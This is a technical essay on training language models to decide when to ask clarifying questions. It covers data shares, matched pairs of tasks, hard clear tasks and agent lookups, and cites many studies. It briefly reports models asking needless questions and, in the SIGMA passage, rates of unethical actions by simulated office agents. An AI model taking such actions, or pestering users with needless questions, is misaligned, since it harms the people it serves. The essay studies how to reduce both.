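| AbgCoQA, questions on passages (Li and colleagues) | Ask | 22% | Existing data set |
| PACIFIC, financial tables (Li and colleagues) | Ask | 16% | Existing data set |
| Banking questions (Katerenchuk and colleagues) | Decline | 18% | Tuned |
| Tool requests (Lin and colleagues) | Decline | 11% | Tuned |
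| Generated audio questions (Gong and colleagues) | Decline | 6.5% | By-product of generation |

Underspecified tasks make up 16%, 22% and 79% of the three data sets that Li and colleagues used, but comparing these data sets doesn't isolate the effect of that share. They also differ in subject, format and difficulty, and PACIFIC is the only one for which Li and colleagues report how often the trained models asked.

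### How often real requests need a question

The share of underspecified tasks in a data set need not match how often they occur in a product. In *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied real requests to a commercial voice assistant that the system had already flagged as ambiguous, for instance because "thirteen" could be confused with "thirty" or because the recording was noisy. About 23% of these needed a clarifying question.

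The share of all requests that needed a question was presumably much lower. If the system flagged one request in ten, for example, the flagged requests that needed a question would make up only 2.3% of the total. Among flagged requests, the rate also depended on the problem. It was 11% when two intentions seemed about equally likely and 61% when the request broke off early, as in "Turn on the".

Kim and colleagues used a model, rather than human labelers, to estimate from the conversation whether the user was satisfied, and counted a question as necessary if the user was not. An ambiguous request that the assistant happened to interpret correctly therefore counted as needing no question. This measure is useful for setting a threshold because it reflects how often proceeding without asking fails. But a user can be dissatisfied for reasons that no question would have fixed, which inflates the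 estimate of how often questions are needed.

Their figures are also old, and most of the flagged requests involved background noise, which doesn't affect a coding or travel assistant that takes typed input. The finding that ambiguity is much more common than the need to ask about it still carries over. The rates can also drift. The overall rate stayed at 23% between the earlier and later halves of the data, but the rate for unclear intentions fell from 15% to 11%.

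The standard for calling a question ambiguous can matter even more. AmbigNQ takes its questions from NQ Open, a collection of real search queries, and 79% of its training questions are labeled ambiguous. After training on financial tables, Li and colleagues' larger model asked for clarification on 9.4% of a sample from NQ Open. They present this as a sign of restraint, which is reasonable if most people who type such a query have an obvious meaning in mind. By AmbigNQ's standard, the same model would miss most of the ambiguous questions. A developer therefore has to choose a standard before estimating how many tasks are underspecified.

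### Why the preferred shares disagree

Changing the share of underspecified tasks usually also changes the number of tasks of each kind. In a set of 10,000 tasks, going from a 10% share to 50% raises the number of underspecified tasks from 1,000 to 5,000 and cuts the number of complete ones from 9,000 to 5,000. A model that then asks more often may be responding to the new proportions, or it may have had more practice at spotting gaps. Training another model on 1,000 tasks of each kind would help separate these explanations, because that set has a 50% share but the same number of underspecified tasks as the 10% mixture. A small share can still contain many examples. For instance, 6.5% of Gong and colleagues' generated questions is about 240,000 examples, over ten times the number of refusal examples in the banking data.

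The length of training matters for the same reason. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the two instruction-tuned models often reached their final refusal rates within 50 steps at shares of 10% or more, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. If training had stopped at step 50, the 10% share would have looked much worse for that model.

Two mixtures with the same share of underspecified tasks can also teach quite different things, depending on which fully specified tasks they include. Suppose 300 of 1,000 training requests lack a date and need one, and the other 700 all state the date. The overall share is 30%, but among requests that don't state a date it is 100%, so the model can learn to ask whenever a request has no date, even if the date is in the user's calendar. Adding more requests that state the date would lower the overall share without changing this. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026)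 addresses the problem by including clear examples that its data-generating model had mistaken for ambiguous ones, alongside easier clear examples.

Wrong labels distort the share further. Song and colleagues checked a sample of the edited problems and found that about 87% were actually unanswerable. By that estimate, a nominal share of 50% is closer to 43%, and training also rewards the model for refusing some problems it could have solved.

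In the banking experiment, the order of training strongly affected how often the model refused, even though refusals made up 18% of the overall training data both times. Katerenchuk and colleagues normally trained first on general financial material and then on banking questions, which included the refusals. That model refused 13.2% of test questions, and 56% of its refusals were correct. When they mixed all the data together from the start, the model refused 46.5% of questions, and only 39% of its refusals were correct. Its answers also became much worse, so the single mixture seems to have damaged the model more broadly.

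Those percentages also show how rarely the model trained with the preferred recipe refused correctly. The test had 258 questions, so the model trained on the single mixture made about 47 correct refusals, and at least that many questions must have been unanswerable. The model trained in stages made about 19 correct refusals, so it caught at most 40% of the unanswerable questions. Given the same results, a bank that worried more about invented answers might have chosen a share higher than 22%.

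The training method can also matter more than the share. When Qiu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model by imitation on the same source data, it detected 64.6% of gaps, compared with 90.8% after reinforcement learning. That 26-point difference is much larger than the 10 points between the best and worst shares in their appendix. For the 3-billion-parameter model, however, imitation did slightly better than reinforcement learning, at 90.3% against 88.0%. Rewards matter at least as much. When Li and colleagues removed their added reward terms, the larger model's ask recall fell from 87% to 9%.

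Finally, most of these results come from single runs. Li and colleagues state that they used one random seed throughout, and the three sets of results for GRIL's default set-up suggest that detection can vary by several points for incidental reasons. Sweeps over a narrow range of shares are especially vulnerable to this noise. A refusal rate of 12% on 258 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a test of that size can't reliably separate shares whose refusal rates differ by 2 points.

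### Matching, balancing or tuning

One policy is to match the share of underspecified tasks in training to their base rate. This works well for reinforcement learning with well-chosen rewards, but a model trained by imitation will then ask too rarely when mistakes are serious. If the base rate is very low, the model may also see too few underspecified tasks to learn from, as happened with Song and colleagues' 1% share.

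Choosing the share also requires an estimate of the base rate of underspecified requests. If a developer has people label 400 real requests and 40 turn out to be underspecified, the estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Suppose an imitating model should start asking when the probability that a request is underspecified reaches 20%. The resampling formula then gives a share of 23% for a base rate of 7%, and 37% for a base rate of 13%. A day or two of labelling therefore narrows the share to roughly that range, but not to a single value.

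Training on equal numbers of both kinds of task gives the model plenty of practice at each and avoids the need to estimate how many real requests are underspecified. But if most real requests are complete, many of the model's questions may be needless. GRIL's 1.5-billion-parameter model had an ask precision of 96% on an evenly mixed test. If its recall and its 3.5% false-alarm rate stayed the same in a product where 10% of requests are underspecified, its precision would be 73%, so more than one question in four would be needless. This may be acceptable if questions are little trouble for users. With a false-alarm rate of 12%, precision would fall to 44%.

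The most dependable policy is to train on several shares and compare the models on held-out tasks, using the costs of the actual product. If b is the base rate, q and w are the costs of a question and a wrong guess as before, and guesses always fail when a detail is missing, the expected cost per request is

q × [b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate] + w × b × (1 − recall).

The held-out tasks don't need the same base rate as the product, because recall and the false-alarm rate come from separate groups of tasks and the formula weights them afterwards. Each group should still resemble real requests of its kind.

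For the booking models trained on 31% and 50% underspecified tasks, again with q = 1 and w = 5, we assume that recall and false-alarm rates stay the same as the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Cost per request, 31% training share | Cost per request, 50% training share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The two models are equally good choices at a base rate of about 13%. A developer choosing between them only needs enough evidence to tell whether the product's base rate is above or below that.

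A sensible sweep would test a few widely spaced shares, such as 15%, 30% and 50%, and repeat each run with different random seeds. This is more informative than testing many closely spaced shares once each. The total number of tasks should stay fixed, with one extra run to check whether the number of underspecified tasks matters more than their share. The test set also has to be large enough, since with 500 complete tasks, a false-alarm rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The best of several noisy results tends to overstate the model's performance, so the developer should measure the chosen model again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

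## Building pairs of the same task with and without a detail

Even a well-chosen share of underspecified tasks doesn't ensure that a model learns to look for the missing detail. Suppose a developer takes complete tasks from a benchmark of long, careful requests and incomplete ones from chat logs, where people write in fragments, so that 90% of the incomplete tasks and 10% of the complete ones are under 30 words long. A model that asks a question whenever a request is that short has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on this data, without checking what any request contains. In a product where half the requests of each kind are under 30 words, the same rule has a recall and a false-alarm rate of 50%, which is no better than chance.

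Building both versions from one task prevents this kind of shortcut. The two versions share a topic, a writing style and nearly all their words, so the model has to notice whether the detail is there to get both right.

### Where the idea comes from

The method began in text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment, from positive to negative or the other way round. The workers were told to make each review fit its new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The original and edited texts together are called *counterfactually augmented data*.

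Simple classifiers trained only on the originals treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. One was 80% accurate on original reviews and 51% accurate on edited ones. The workers had kept such words when they reversed each review's verdict, so in the combined data "horror" appeared about as often in praise as in criticism and no longer helped predict the label.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to testing. A *contrast set* is a test item plus small edits of it that usually change the right answer. A model passes a set only if it gets every item in it right. If each set consists of a complete request and its incomplete version, a model that always asks or never asks fails every set.

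Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of the training data because a model that trains on them may learn a new simple rule from how people made the edits. Anyone who trains on matched pairs takes this risk. They also doubted that programs could make such edits reliably, since changing the right answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. Removing a detail is easier than reversing an opinion, but a person or a program still has to check that the detail mattered.

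### Four ways to make the incomplete version

In GRIL, the reinforcement learning method for incomplete mathematics problems, a program splits each problem into sentences and randomly deletes one that contains a digit and isn't a question. A language model then judges whether the problem can still be solved. If not, the program keeps the shortened problem and stores the deleted sentence as the reply. Otherwise it labels the sentence redundant. Qiu and colleagues also had people check a random sample.

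In one of their shortened problems, the solver must add the remainders from dividing "the same integer" by 3 and by 5. The deleted sentence specified that the integer leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 15. That makes the two remainders 1 and 2, so the answer is 3. Without that sentence, the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 6.

If the model that judges solvability calls a solvable problem unsolvable, training rewards a needless question. If it overlooks a real gap, the program discards a useful example, and the remaining gaps are mostly obvious. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022) gives a fact-checking example of the second error. After a word that qualified a number was deleted, people judged the evidence insufficient to support a claim, but two of three models still found it sufficient.

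Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) worked with GitHub issues, in which programmers report bugs and request changes. They used a language model to remove selected information from each issue, compare the result with the original to identify what was missing, and write questions about it. They then discarded questions that mentioned something found only in the full issue. For instance, if only the full issue names the function `parse_header`, an example question naming it would teach a model given the shortened issue to invent names.

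CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes questions for a separate coding agent, was trained on these examples. The agent solved 36.8% of 250 shortened issues with CLARITI's questions, compared with 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the full issues. It solved 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, a negligible difference from CLARITI's result, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per issue and CLARITI asked 3.0.

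CLARITI's training data uses the full issue only as an answer key. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe no examples in which the model sees a complete issue and should ask nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often asked about details already in the issue, as one would expect from training only on incomplete issues, and they used reinforcement learning to correct this. The tests also used only shortened issues, so they don't measure how often the model asks questions when the issue is complete.

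Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite the whole prompt, keeping the user's intent but replacing specifics with generalities. Each task appeared 13 times in the training data, 12 times with a vague prompt and once with the precise original, so 92% of the prompts were underspecified. Even so, the model continued to ask rarely when prompts were precise. With vague prompts, the share of tasks on which it asked rose from 50% to 100% when the job was to find the code that needed changing, and from 51% to 85% on research questions.

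One reason may be that the two versions are easy to tell apart. A vague rewrite tends to be shorter and more general throughout, so a simple rule like "ask if the prompt is short" might do almost as well on this test. When 33 programmers tried the model, they began their sessions with a short message, and the model asked questions in 98% of sessions. The programmers judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases, but some complained that the questions were excessive or generic.

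The method also works for decisions other than whether to ask. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow a written description of good behaviour. The model wrote 7,137 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one fact that changes the right action, such as whether someone has authorised it. The model then checked every pair. The grading criteria had to accept a good sample response, reject bad ones and agree with the written description. The model also had to fail a criterion on at least one of the two tasks.

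That last check would also suit training on questions, because a model that already asks about the incomplete version and proceeds with the complete one would learn little from the pair. The checks seem worth doing. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the unchecked drafts, the rate of unethical actions in a test with simulated office agents was 20.3%, compared with 9.0% for the checked pairs.

| Project | How the versions differ | Role of the complete version in training |
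|---|---|---|
| GRIL (Qiu and colleagues) | One sentence with a number | Half the problems are complete, but not necessarily the same ones |
| CLARITI (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | Selected information from an issue | Answer key |
| Vague prompts (Sun and colleagues) | Specifics throughout the prompt | One of 13 copies of each task |
| SIGMA (Zhang and colleagues) | One fact that changes the right action | Both versions are training tasks |

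Deleting a detail keeps the two versions most alike, while rewriting the task produces more natural text but introduces more differences. In sentiment classification, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) found that looser machine-written edits sometimes made better training data than minimal edits by hand. The two methods also tend to produce different gaps, since deletion leaves a detail out and rewriting often leaves it vague. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tests the two kinds of gap separately by comparing each full task with versions in which the goal or the context is either ambiguous or missing. A training set built with only one method may prepare a model poorly for the other kind of gap.

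### A coding task as two training records

A company that wants to remove duplicates from its customer file might make this complete request: "Add `remove_duplicates` to `dedupe.py`. It should leave one row per email address, the one with the latest `updated_at` date." A developer could delete the last phrase, but should first check that the request is underspecified without it.

The clause changes the result, because keeping the oldest row would preserve old addresses and phone numbers, and the tests would fail. A clause such as "add a short comment above the function" would not qualify, since most users would accept the result either way. The user can probably supply the missing rule, because it concerns the company's own customers. But the rule to keep the newest record must not already be in the project's documentation.

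| | Complete version | Incomplete version |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Add `remove_duplicates` to `dedupe.py`. It should leave one row per email address, the one with the latest `updated_at` date." | "Add `remove_duplicates` to `dedupe.py`. It should leave one row per email address." |
| Context | The code and documentation, with no rule about which row to keep | The same |
| Right first action | Write the function | Ask which row to keep when several share an address |
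| Next step | Run the tests | Use the reply to write the function, then run the same tests |

If the model has to open files to see the context, it makes sense for it to read them first in both versions, then take the actions in the table. For supervised fine-tuning, each record consists of the first three rows of the table. In reinforcement learning, the same tests can grade both versions, because the finished function should be identical.

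### What a model learns from a pair

A very simple model shows why pairs work and how they can go wrong. Let e be +1 if the detail is missing and −1 if it is present, and let c stand for something the two versions share, such as the topic. The model computes its probability of asking from w₁e + w₂c, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂. The target is 1 for the incomplete version and 0 for the complete one. Each example changes a weight in proportion to the model's error (the target minus the predicted probability) times that weight's input (e for w₁, c for w₂).

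An untrained model predicts 50% for both, so its errors are +0.5 and −0.5. The changes to w₂ are then +0.5c and −0.5c, which cancel. The changes to w₁ are 0.5 × 1 and −0.5 × −1, which add up to 1. The pair therefore teaches the model to rely on the detail and ignore the topic.

The drawback is that the model also learns to ignore information that both versions share, even when it matters. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar calculation to explain why models trained on edited reviews can rely too heavily on the kinds of words that editors change. Such a model may recognise "good" but miss the doubt in "Is it a good movie ????"

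Pairs of flight requests that differ only in whether they state a date give the model no practice in checking the calendar. A developer can correct this by changing the context instead. For example, both requests could say "Book my flight to the Vienna conference", with the conference listed in one calendar but not in the other. The request with the listing looks incomplete, but the model can find the date in the calendar.

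The calculation also helps decide whether to put both versions in the same batch, the set of examples used in one training step. If they share a batch, their changes to w₂ cancel immediately; otherwise the changes cancel only on average, and the model may pick up accidental patterns in the meantime. The *PairCFR* experiments kept each original and its edit in one batch and added a training objective that pushes texts with different labels apart in the model's internal representation. The other texts in the batch help keep the model from fixating on the edited words, so the edit should have less effect in larger batches.

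This result comes from classifiers trained with a special objective, and it may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Batching pairs together is still a reasonable default because it takes almost no extra effort. The two versions shouldn't share a context window, because the model could then read the missing detail in the other version. With GRPO, each version also needs its own group of attempts. In a joint group, attempts at the easier version would score above average whether or not the model asked a question.

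### Pairs of tasks and pairs of responses

Papers on training also use "pair" for a *preference pair*, which is one prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such data, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

*Learning to Clarify* (2024) introduced action-based contrastive self-training, a way to make preference pairs for questions. Each turn in the training conversations has a label for the right action, such as asking or answering. The current model writes a response, and a classifier identifies its action. If the action is wrong, the response becomes the rejected one in the pair. If it is right, a simulated user answers any questions the model asks until the model gives its final answer. The resulting conversation becomes the preferred response if the outcome is good enough and the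 rejected one if it isn't.

A preference pair needs only one version of a task, so a data set can hold thousands of preference pairs without including any task both with and without a detail. If all its prompts are incomplete, the preferred response is always to ask, and the training is still one-sided.

The two kinds of pair work well together. For the complete version of the coding task, the preferred response is to write the function and the rejected one is to ask which row to keep. For the incomplete version, the preference is reversed. Since asking is preferred in one version and rejected in the other, the model gains nothing by asking more or less often overall.

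*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) describes training a model to adopt some of a user's dialect without imposing it on people who write standard English. When trained on one-sided preference pairs, the model replied to users of Singlish, the English of Singapore, with 10.4 times the users' own density of dialect features, compared with 0.79 times when trained on two-sided data. The one-sided model also used dialect in replies to people who hadn't used any. A model trained to ask questions could overshoot for the same reason, although that is a different behaviour.

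### Removing the traces of editing

Deleting a detail from a task often leaves traces that don't reflect how real users omit things. In GRIL's remainder problem, "the same integer" refers to an integer that the text no longer mentions. Another of its problems asks for "unknown variable x" although the sentence that introduced x is gone. A model could learn to spot these broken references and still miss the gap in a fluent request. Other likely traces are a numbered list that skips from 1 to 3, "as described above" with nothing above, and an empty heading.

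Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their deletions may leave artefacts. They also tested GRIL on three sets of incomplete problems that other researchers had made, partly by hand. The model detected 99% and 89% of the gaps in two of these sets, so it hadn't merely learned to spot the kind of deletion it was trained on. It detected 72% in the third set, which came from the same collection of grade-school problems as one of GRIL's own tests. GRIL-trained models had detected 80% to 97% on that test. Artefacts could explain part of the difference, although the other researchers' problems may simply have been harder.

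Careful human editing leaves traces too. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell edited film reviews from originals, and it was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The traces did little harm in their data because workers had made positive reviews negative and negative ones positive, so an edited review was equally likely to be either. But if incomplete tasks are made by deleting details from complete ones, every incomplete task has been edited and every complete one is untouched, so the model can learn to ask whenever it detects editing.

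The best remedy is to edit both versions. If a language model rewrites a request to remove a detail, it can also rewrite the original while keeping the detail, so that both have the same style. Deleting a sentence that GRIL labels redundant also helps, because the problem is still complete but shows the marks of deletion. Atanasova similarly added a distracting sentence to some of the evidence for a claim, which leaves the right label unchanged. A developer can also start with a real incomplete request and insert the detail that the user supplied later.

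Training a small classifier to tell edited complete tasks from untouched complete tasks can show whether editing leaves detectable traces. If it doesn't, the classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%. Comparing complete with incomplete tasks would not test this, because the classifier might succeed by detecting the missing detail itself.

An edit can also fail to remove the detail completely. A user may mention a date twice, or the name of a test may reveal the expected behaviour. For their evaluation data, Vijayvargiya and colleagues read 50 of the rewritten issues to confirm that each one omitted the intended information, kept everything else and still looked like a plausible issue. A sample of 50 would probably reveal a frequent fault, but if 2% of the rewrites were bad, there would be about a one in three chance that the sample contained none of them.

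### Splitting the data and adjusting the share

Both versions of a task belong in the same set, either training or test. If the complete coding request is in the training set and the incomplete one is in the test set, the model may remember that the function should keep the newest row and write it correctly without asking. The test would then count this as a failure to ask or a lucky guess, when the model had seen the answer in training.

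The simplest safeguard is to split the original tasks into training and test sets before making the pairs. Tasks from the same project can also share conventions, so it is safer to split by project. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took their training and test issues from different code repositories.

Using every pair once makes 50% of the tasks underspecified, but a developer can lower this share by adding complete tasks. For example, adding 1,250 complete tasks to 1,000 pairs gives the 31% share from the booking example. The extra tasks should come from the same source as the pairs, or their length and style will again help the model guess which tasks are complete.

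### Whether pairing adds anything to balance

A set of matched pairs has equal numbers of complete and incomplete tasks, and both kinds come from the same source. Either property could explain a good result even if the pairing itself had no benefit. None of the four projects above isolates the effect of pairing. Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of checking, rewards, the written description and the amount of data, but kept the pairs throughout. Their comparison methods used a similar number of unpaired prompts and did worse, but those prompts also lacked the checks and grading criteria.

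The closest test is in the film review experiment. Kaushik and colleagues compared 1,700 original reviews plus their edited versions with 3,400 unrelated originals, so the amount of data was the same. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network trained from scratch.

| Test data | Bi-LSTM, unrelated reviews | Bi-LSTM, pairs | BERT, unrelated reviews | BERT, pairs |
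|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 80.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 59.6% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The large gains on edited reviews are unsurprising, since only the paired training data included edited reviews. The last three rows are better evidence because nobody had edited those texts. Across five types of model and these three sources, training on the pairs gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT gained less than the Bi-LSTM, perhaps because it had already learned from a lot of other text. Today's language models have learned from far more, so they may gain even less.

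In the *PairCFR* comparison, by contrast, a T5 language model with ordinary training on paired reviews did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text than one trained on the same amount of unedited data. But the second model also used a different training objective, so this isn't a clean test of pairing either.

Even the film review experiment changes two things at once, because the paired set contains edited text and the other set doesn't. To isolate the effect of pairing on when a model asks questions, a researcher could start with 2,000 complete tasks and train one model on both the complete and incomplete versions of 1,000 of them. A second model would get the complete versions of 1,000 tasks and the incomplete versions of the other 1,000, assigned at random. Both sets would have 2,000 examples, half of them incomplete, drawn from the same source and edited in the same way.

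I expect the second model to do nearly as well when there is plenty of data. Random assignment already makes length, topic and style unrelated to whether a detail is missing, apart from chance differences, and the second model sees twice as many distinct tasks. Pairing removes most of those differences, which should matter most in sets of a few hundred tasks.

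## Adding clear tasks that look unclear

In most matched pairs, the complete version states the key detail in the request itself. In real use, that detail is often somewhere else, such as in an earlier message, a file or a database. The request is then a *hard clear task*, a fully specified task that looks underspecified because the key detail is in the context rather than the request. A model trained without such tasks may learn to ask whenever the wording looks vague.

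### Why ordinary clear tasks are not enough

The hard clear task below comes from *A Small Model Asks Better* (October 2026). The other task ends with the same message, but the earlier message is different.

| | Hard clear task | Underspecified task |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier message | "I work in the Northeast division." | "I'm comparing the Northeast and Midwest divisions." |
| Final message | "When are the services of this division available?" | The same |
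| Right response | Give the Northeast division's hours | Ask which division |

The final message alone doesn't settle whether to ask. The model has to check how many divisions the user has mentioned.

Clear tasks picked at random rarely require the model to check earlier messages, because most resemble "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a training set has 1,000 underspecified requests, all containing a vague phrase like "this division" or "it", and 2,000 random clear ones, of which only 40 contain such a phrase. A model that asks a question whenever it sees such a phrase is right on 98.7% of the set, so learning to check earlier messages would barely improve its score. If the developer adds 800 hard clear tasks that all contain a vague phrase, the same rule is right only 78% of the time. Among requests with a vague phrase, the underspecified share falls from 96% to 54%, although the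 share in the whole set falls only from 33% to 26%.

### Making examples from a language model's mistakes

*A Small Model Asks Better*, by Lihong He, Lucian Popa and Marina Danilevsky of IBM, introduces ClariEdge, a data set for assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its conversations cover Wikipedia topics, technical documentation, finance and government services.

| Category | Training examples | Test examples | Typical final question |
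|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 967 | 104 | "How did the fast food chain establish a significant presence in the US?", with documents on several chains |
| Easy clear | 1,800 | 200 | "What is the capital of France?" |
| Hard clear | 742 | 79 | "When are the services of this division available?", after the user has named the division |

The researchers got hard examples of clear questions by asking a language model, Mistral-Large-3, to write ambiguous questions and keeping the ones that turned out to be clear. The model read 793 conversations and ended each with a question about a type of thing that the conversation mentioned several times, such as an artist or a product. For 228 other, longer conversations, it also reasoned step by step, checked its question and revised it.

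The researchers then read and sorted every question. "Did he have a significant impact on the movement?" was ambiguous because the conversation had introduced several Dadaist artists. "What are their capabilities?" became a hard clear example because the assistant had just been describing bots, and "their" could only refer to them. Some clear questions had no pronoun to resolve. "Which one has the best battery life?" calls for a comparison of all the products under discussion, and "Price?" is a request for the price of each.

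This is an efficient way to find hard clear tasks, since each one has already misled a capable model. However, it relies on people to sort the tasks correctly. To check the labels, two of the researchers independently classified 80 test examples (20 ambiguous, 20 hard clear and 40 easy clear). Their Cohen's kappa was 0.875, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The reviewers disagreed on only four examples, but all four were hard clear examples, a fifth of that category. Without the 40 easy examples, kappa falls to about 0.8. Some of these questions are probably borderline, and a model trained on them learns one team's view of which tasks are clear. A developer could discard the examples on which reviewers disagree, because training on either label would penalise a reasonable response.

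### Training without the hard clear examples

The researchers trained Granite-4.0-micro, a model with 3 billion parameters, once on the full training set and once without the hard clear examples. Removing those examples lowered accuracy on hard clear queries from 87.3% to 35.4% and raised detection of ambiguous queries from 84.6% to 97.1%. Ask precision on the whole test set fell from 87% to 64%.

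The second model's higher recall could come from a lower asking threshold alone. To check this, the last column below estimates the first model's results if it had kept its discrimination but lowered its threshold until its recall reached 97.1%. The estimate again assumes that the model's evidence follows bell curves of equal width.

| | With hard clear examples | Without them | Lower threshold only (estimate) |
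|---|---|---|---|
| Ask recall | 84.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| False-alarm rate, easy clear | 1.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate, hard clear | 12.7% | 64.6% | 40% |

The second model became worse at telling ambiguous queries from clear ones that resemble them, rather than more likely to ask questions in general. A lower threshold for asking would have led to more needless questions on easy clear queries than the model asked, and fewer on hard clear ones.

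The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the hard clear examples, because removing all 742 of them also raised the underspecified share from 28% to 35% and shrank the training set from 3,509 examples to 2,767. The change in share probably explains only a small part of the difference. By the odds formula, it multiplies the odds of a missing detail by 1.4, which would turn a one-in-eight chance into one in six. The effect of the smaller training set is harder to rule out. Replacing the hard clear examples with 742 more easy ones would have kept both the size and the share constant.

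The researchers also scored how well the models' questions listed the possible meanings. The score was 89.5% with the hard clear examples and 84.9% without them. Some of the difference may arise because the model without those examples asked about 13 more of the ambiguous queries, and those 13 may have been harder.

They did not test how many hard clear examples a model needs, but the booking example shows how easily a developer can lose them. Of its 80 requests that don't mention a date, 45 are underspecified and 35 are complete. Randomly discarding three-quarters of all complete tasks, the share given by the resampling formula, would leave about nine of those 35. Asking would then be right for 84% of the remaining requests without a date, up from 56%. It is safer to keep all 35 and discard more of the requests that state the date in full. Because this departs from the formula, the developer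 would then need to measure the trained model's threshold.

### How prompted models handle the same queries

The ClariEdge test also compared trained models with others that received only instructions. The table shows what percentage of each category each model classified correctly.

| Model | Ambiguous | Easy clear | Hard clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |
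| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 80.8% | 83.0% | 65.8% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, prompted | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, trained | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification on nearly every ambiguous query and about half of the hard clear ones. The older GPT-4o did so on about half of the ambiguous queries and few of the hard clear ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, the two models are about equally good at telling these categories apart and differ mainly in how readily they ask.

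Before training, Granite-4.1-3B asked clarifying questions on about 44% of hard clear queries but only 27% of ambiguous ones, which is worse than asking at random. Training on ClariEdge fixed this. The trained model's lead over the prompted models must come partly from learning the researchers' standard for when to ask, which the prompted models knew only from a short prompt.

GPT-5.6 Sol correctly classified 29.2% of the new hard clear queries about banking and 38.7% of those about telecommunications. Granite-4.0-micro, trained on the original four subjects, correctly classified 93.1% and 89.3%. The researchers produced these queries by the same process as the original ones, so the result shows that the skill transfers to new subjects, but not whether it transfers to queries from another source.

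### Details an agent can find for itself

An agent, a model that uses tools over several steps, can look for a missing detail in more places. In the earlier coding task, the incomplete request didn't specify which customer record to keep. If the project's documentation contains the line "When merging duplicates, keep the latest `updated_at`", the same request becomes a clear task that looks unclear. The model should read the documentation and write the function. The incomplete version should have documentation of similar length about something else, or the model may learn to proceed whenever documentation exists.

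Agents often have to choose between asking the user and checking another source. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, analysed 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks. In 89.1% of them, the information at issue was in records, rules or other sources the agent could check, and in 10.9% it had to come from the user. One agent asked the user for a ticket number that its tools could have retrieved. These are percentages of steps within tasks, so they don't measure how often requests are underspecified.

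Their method separates the two cases by generating five interpretations of the user's goal and estimating the agent's next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. For example, "a later flight" could mean later that day or later that week, and searching a database wouldn't show which one the user meant. If the interpretations broadly agree but the right action is still uncertain under each one, the agent looks for more information. A developer could use the same procedure to sort candidate training tasks, although Li and colleagues used it to guide a working agent.

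In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) included lookups in their training data. In one example, they replaced the order number "ORD-55821" with "the blue standing desk I ordered on March 3rd" and added a tool for searching orders. The search returned several orders, only one of which matched. Their 30,433 training examples also included requests with a missing value that only the user could supply. Where possible, they paired each of these with a version that the model could carry out immediately.

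They used a language model to estimate how often such cases occur in existing data sets. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how often asking is right when a value is missing.

| Training data | Look the value up | Ask the user | Asking is right when a value is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-MT-5k | 27.6% | 26.5% | 49% |
| StateAlign | 9.9% | 13.1% | 57% |
| ToolMind | 4.9% | 7.1% | 59% |
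| ToolACE | 0.8% | 6.5% | 89% |
| Glaive-v2 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The estimated number of lookups in Glaive-v2 is zero, so a model trained on it alone could learn to ask about every missing value. The estimate for When2Call's examples is also zero.

After training on the StateAlign data, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the lookup in 88.2% of cases that needed one, up from 75.2%. It still chose the right tool in 97% of cases where the value was already available. But the test pairs came from the pool of training data, so some of the gain may be memorisation. The results also don't show how many failures were needless questions and how many were invented values.

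Sun and colleagues instead used the reward to discourage needless questions. In their coding tasks, the largest penalty was for questions that the user could answer only by inspecting code or debugging. In their research tasks, it was for questions about information the agent should have retrieved itself.

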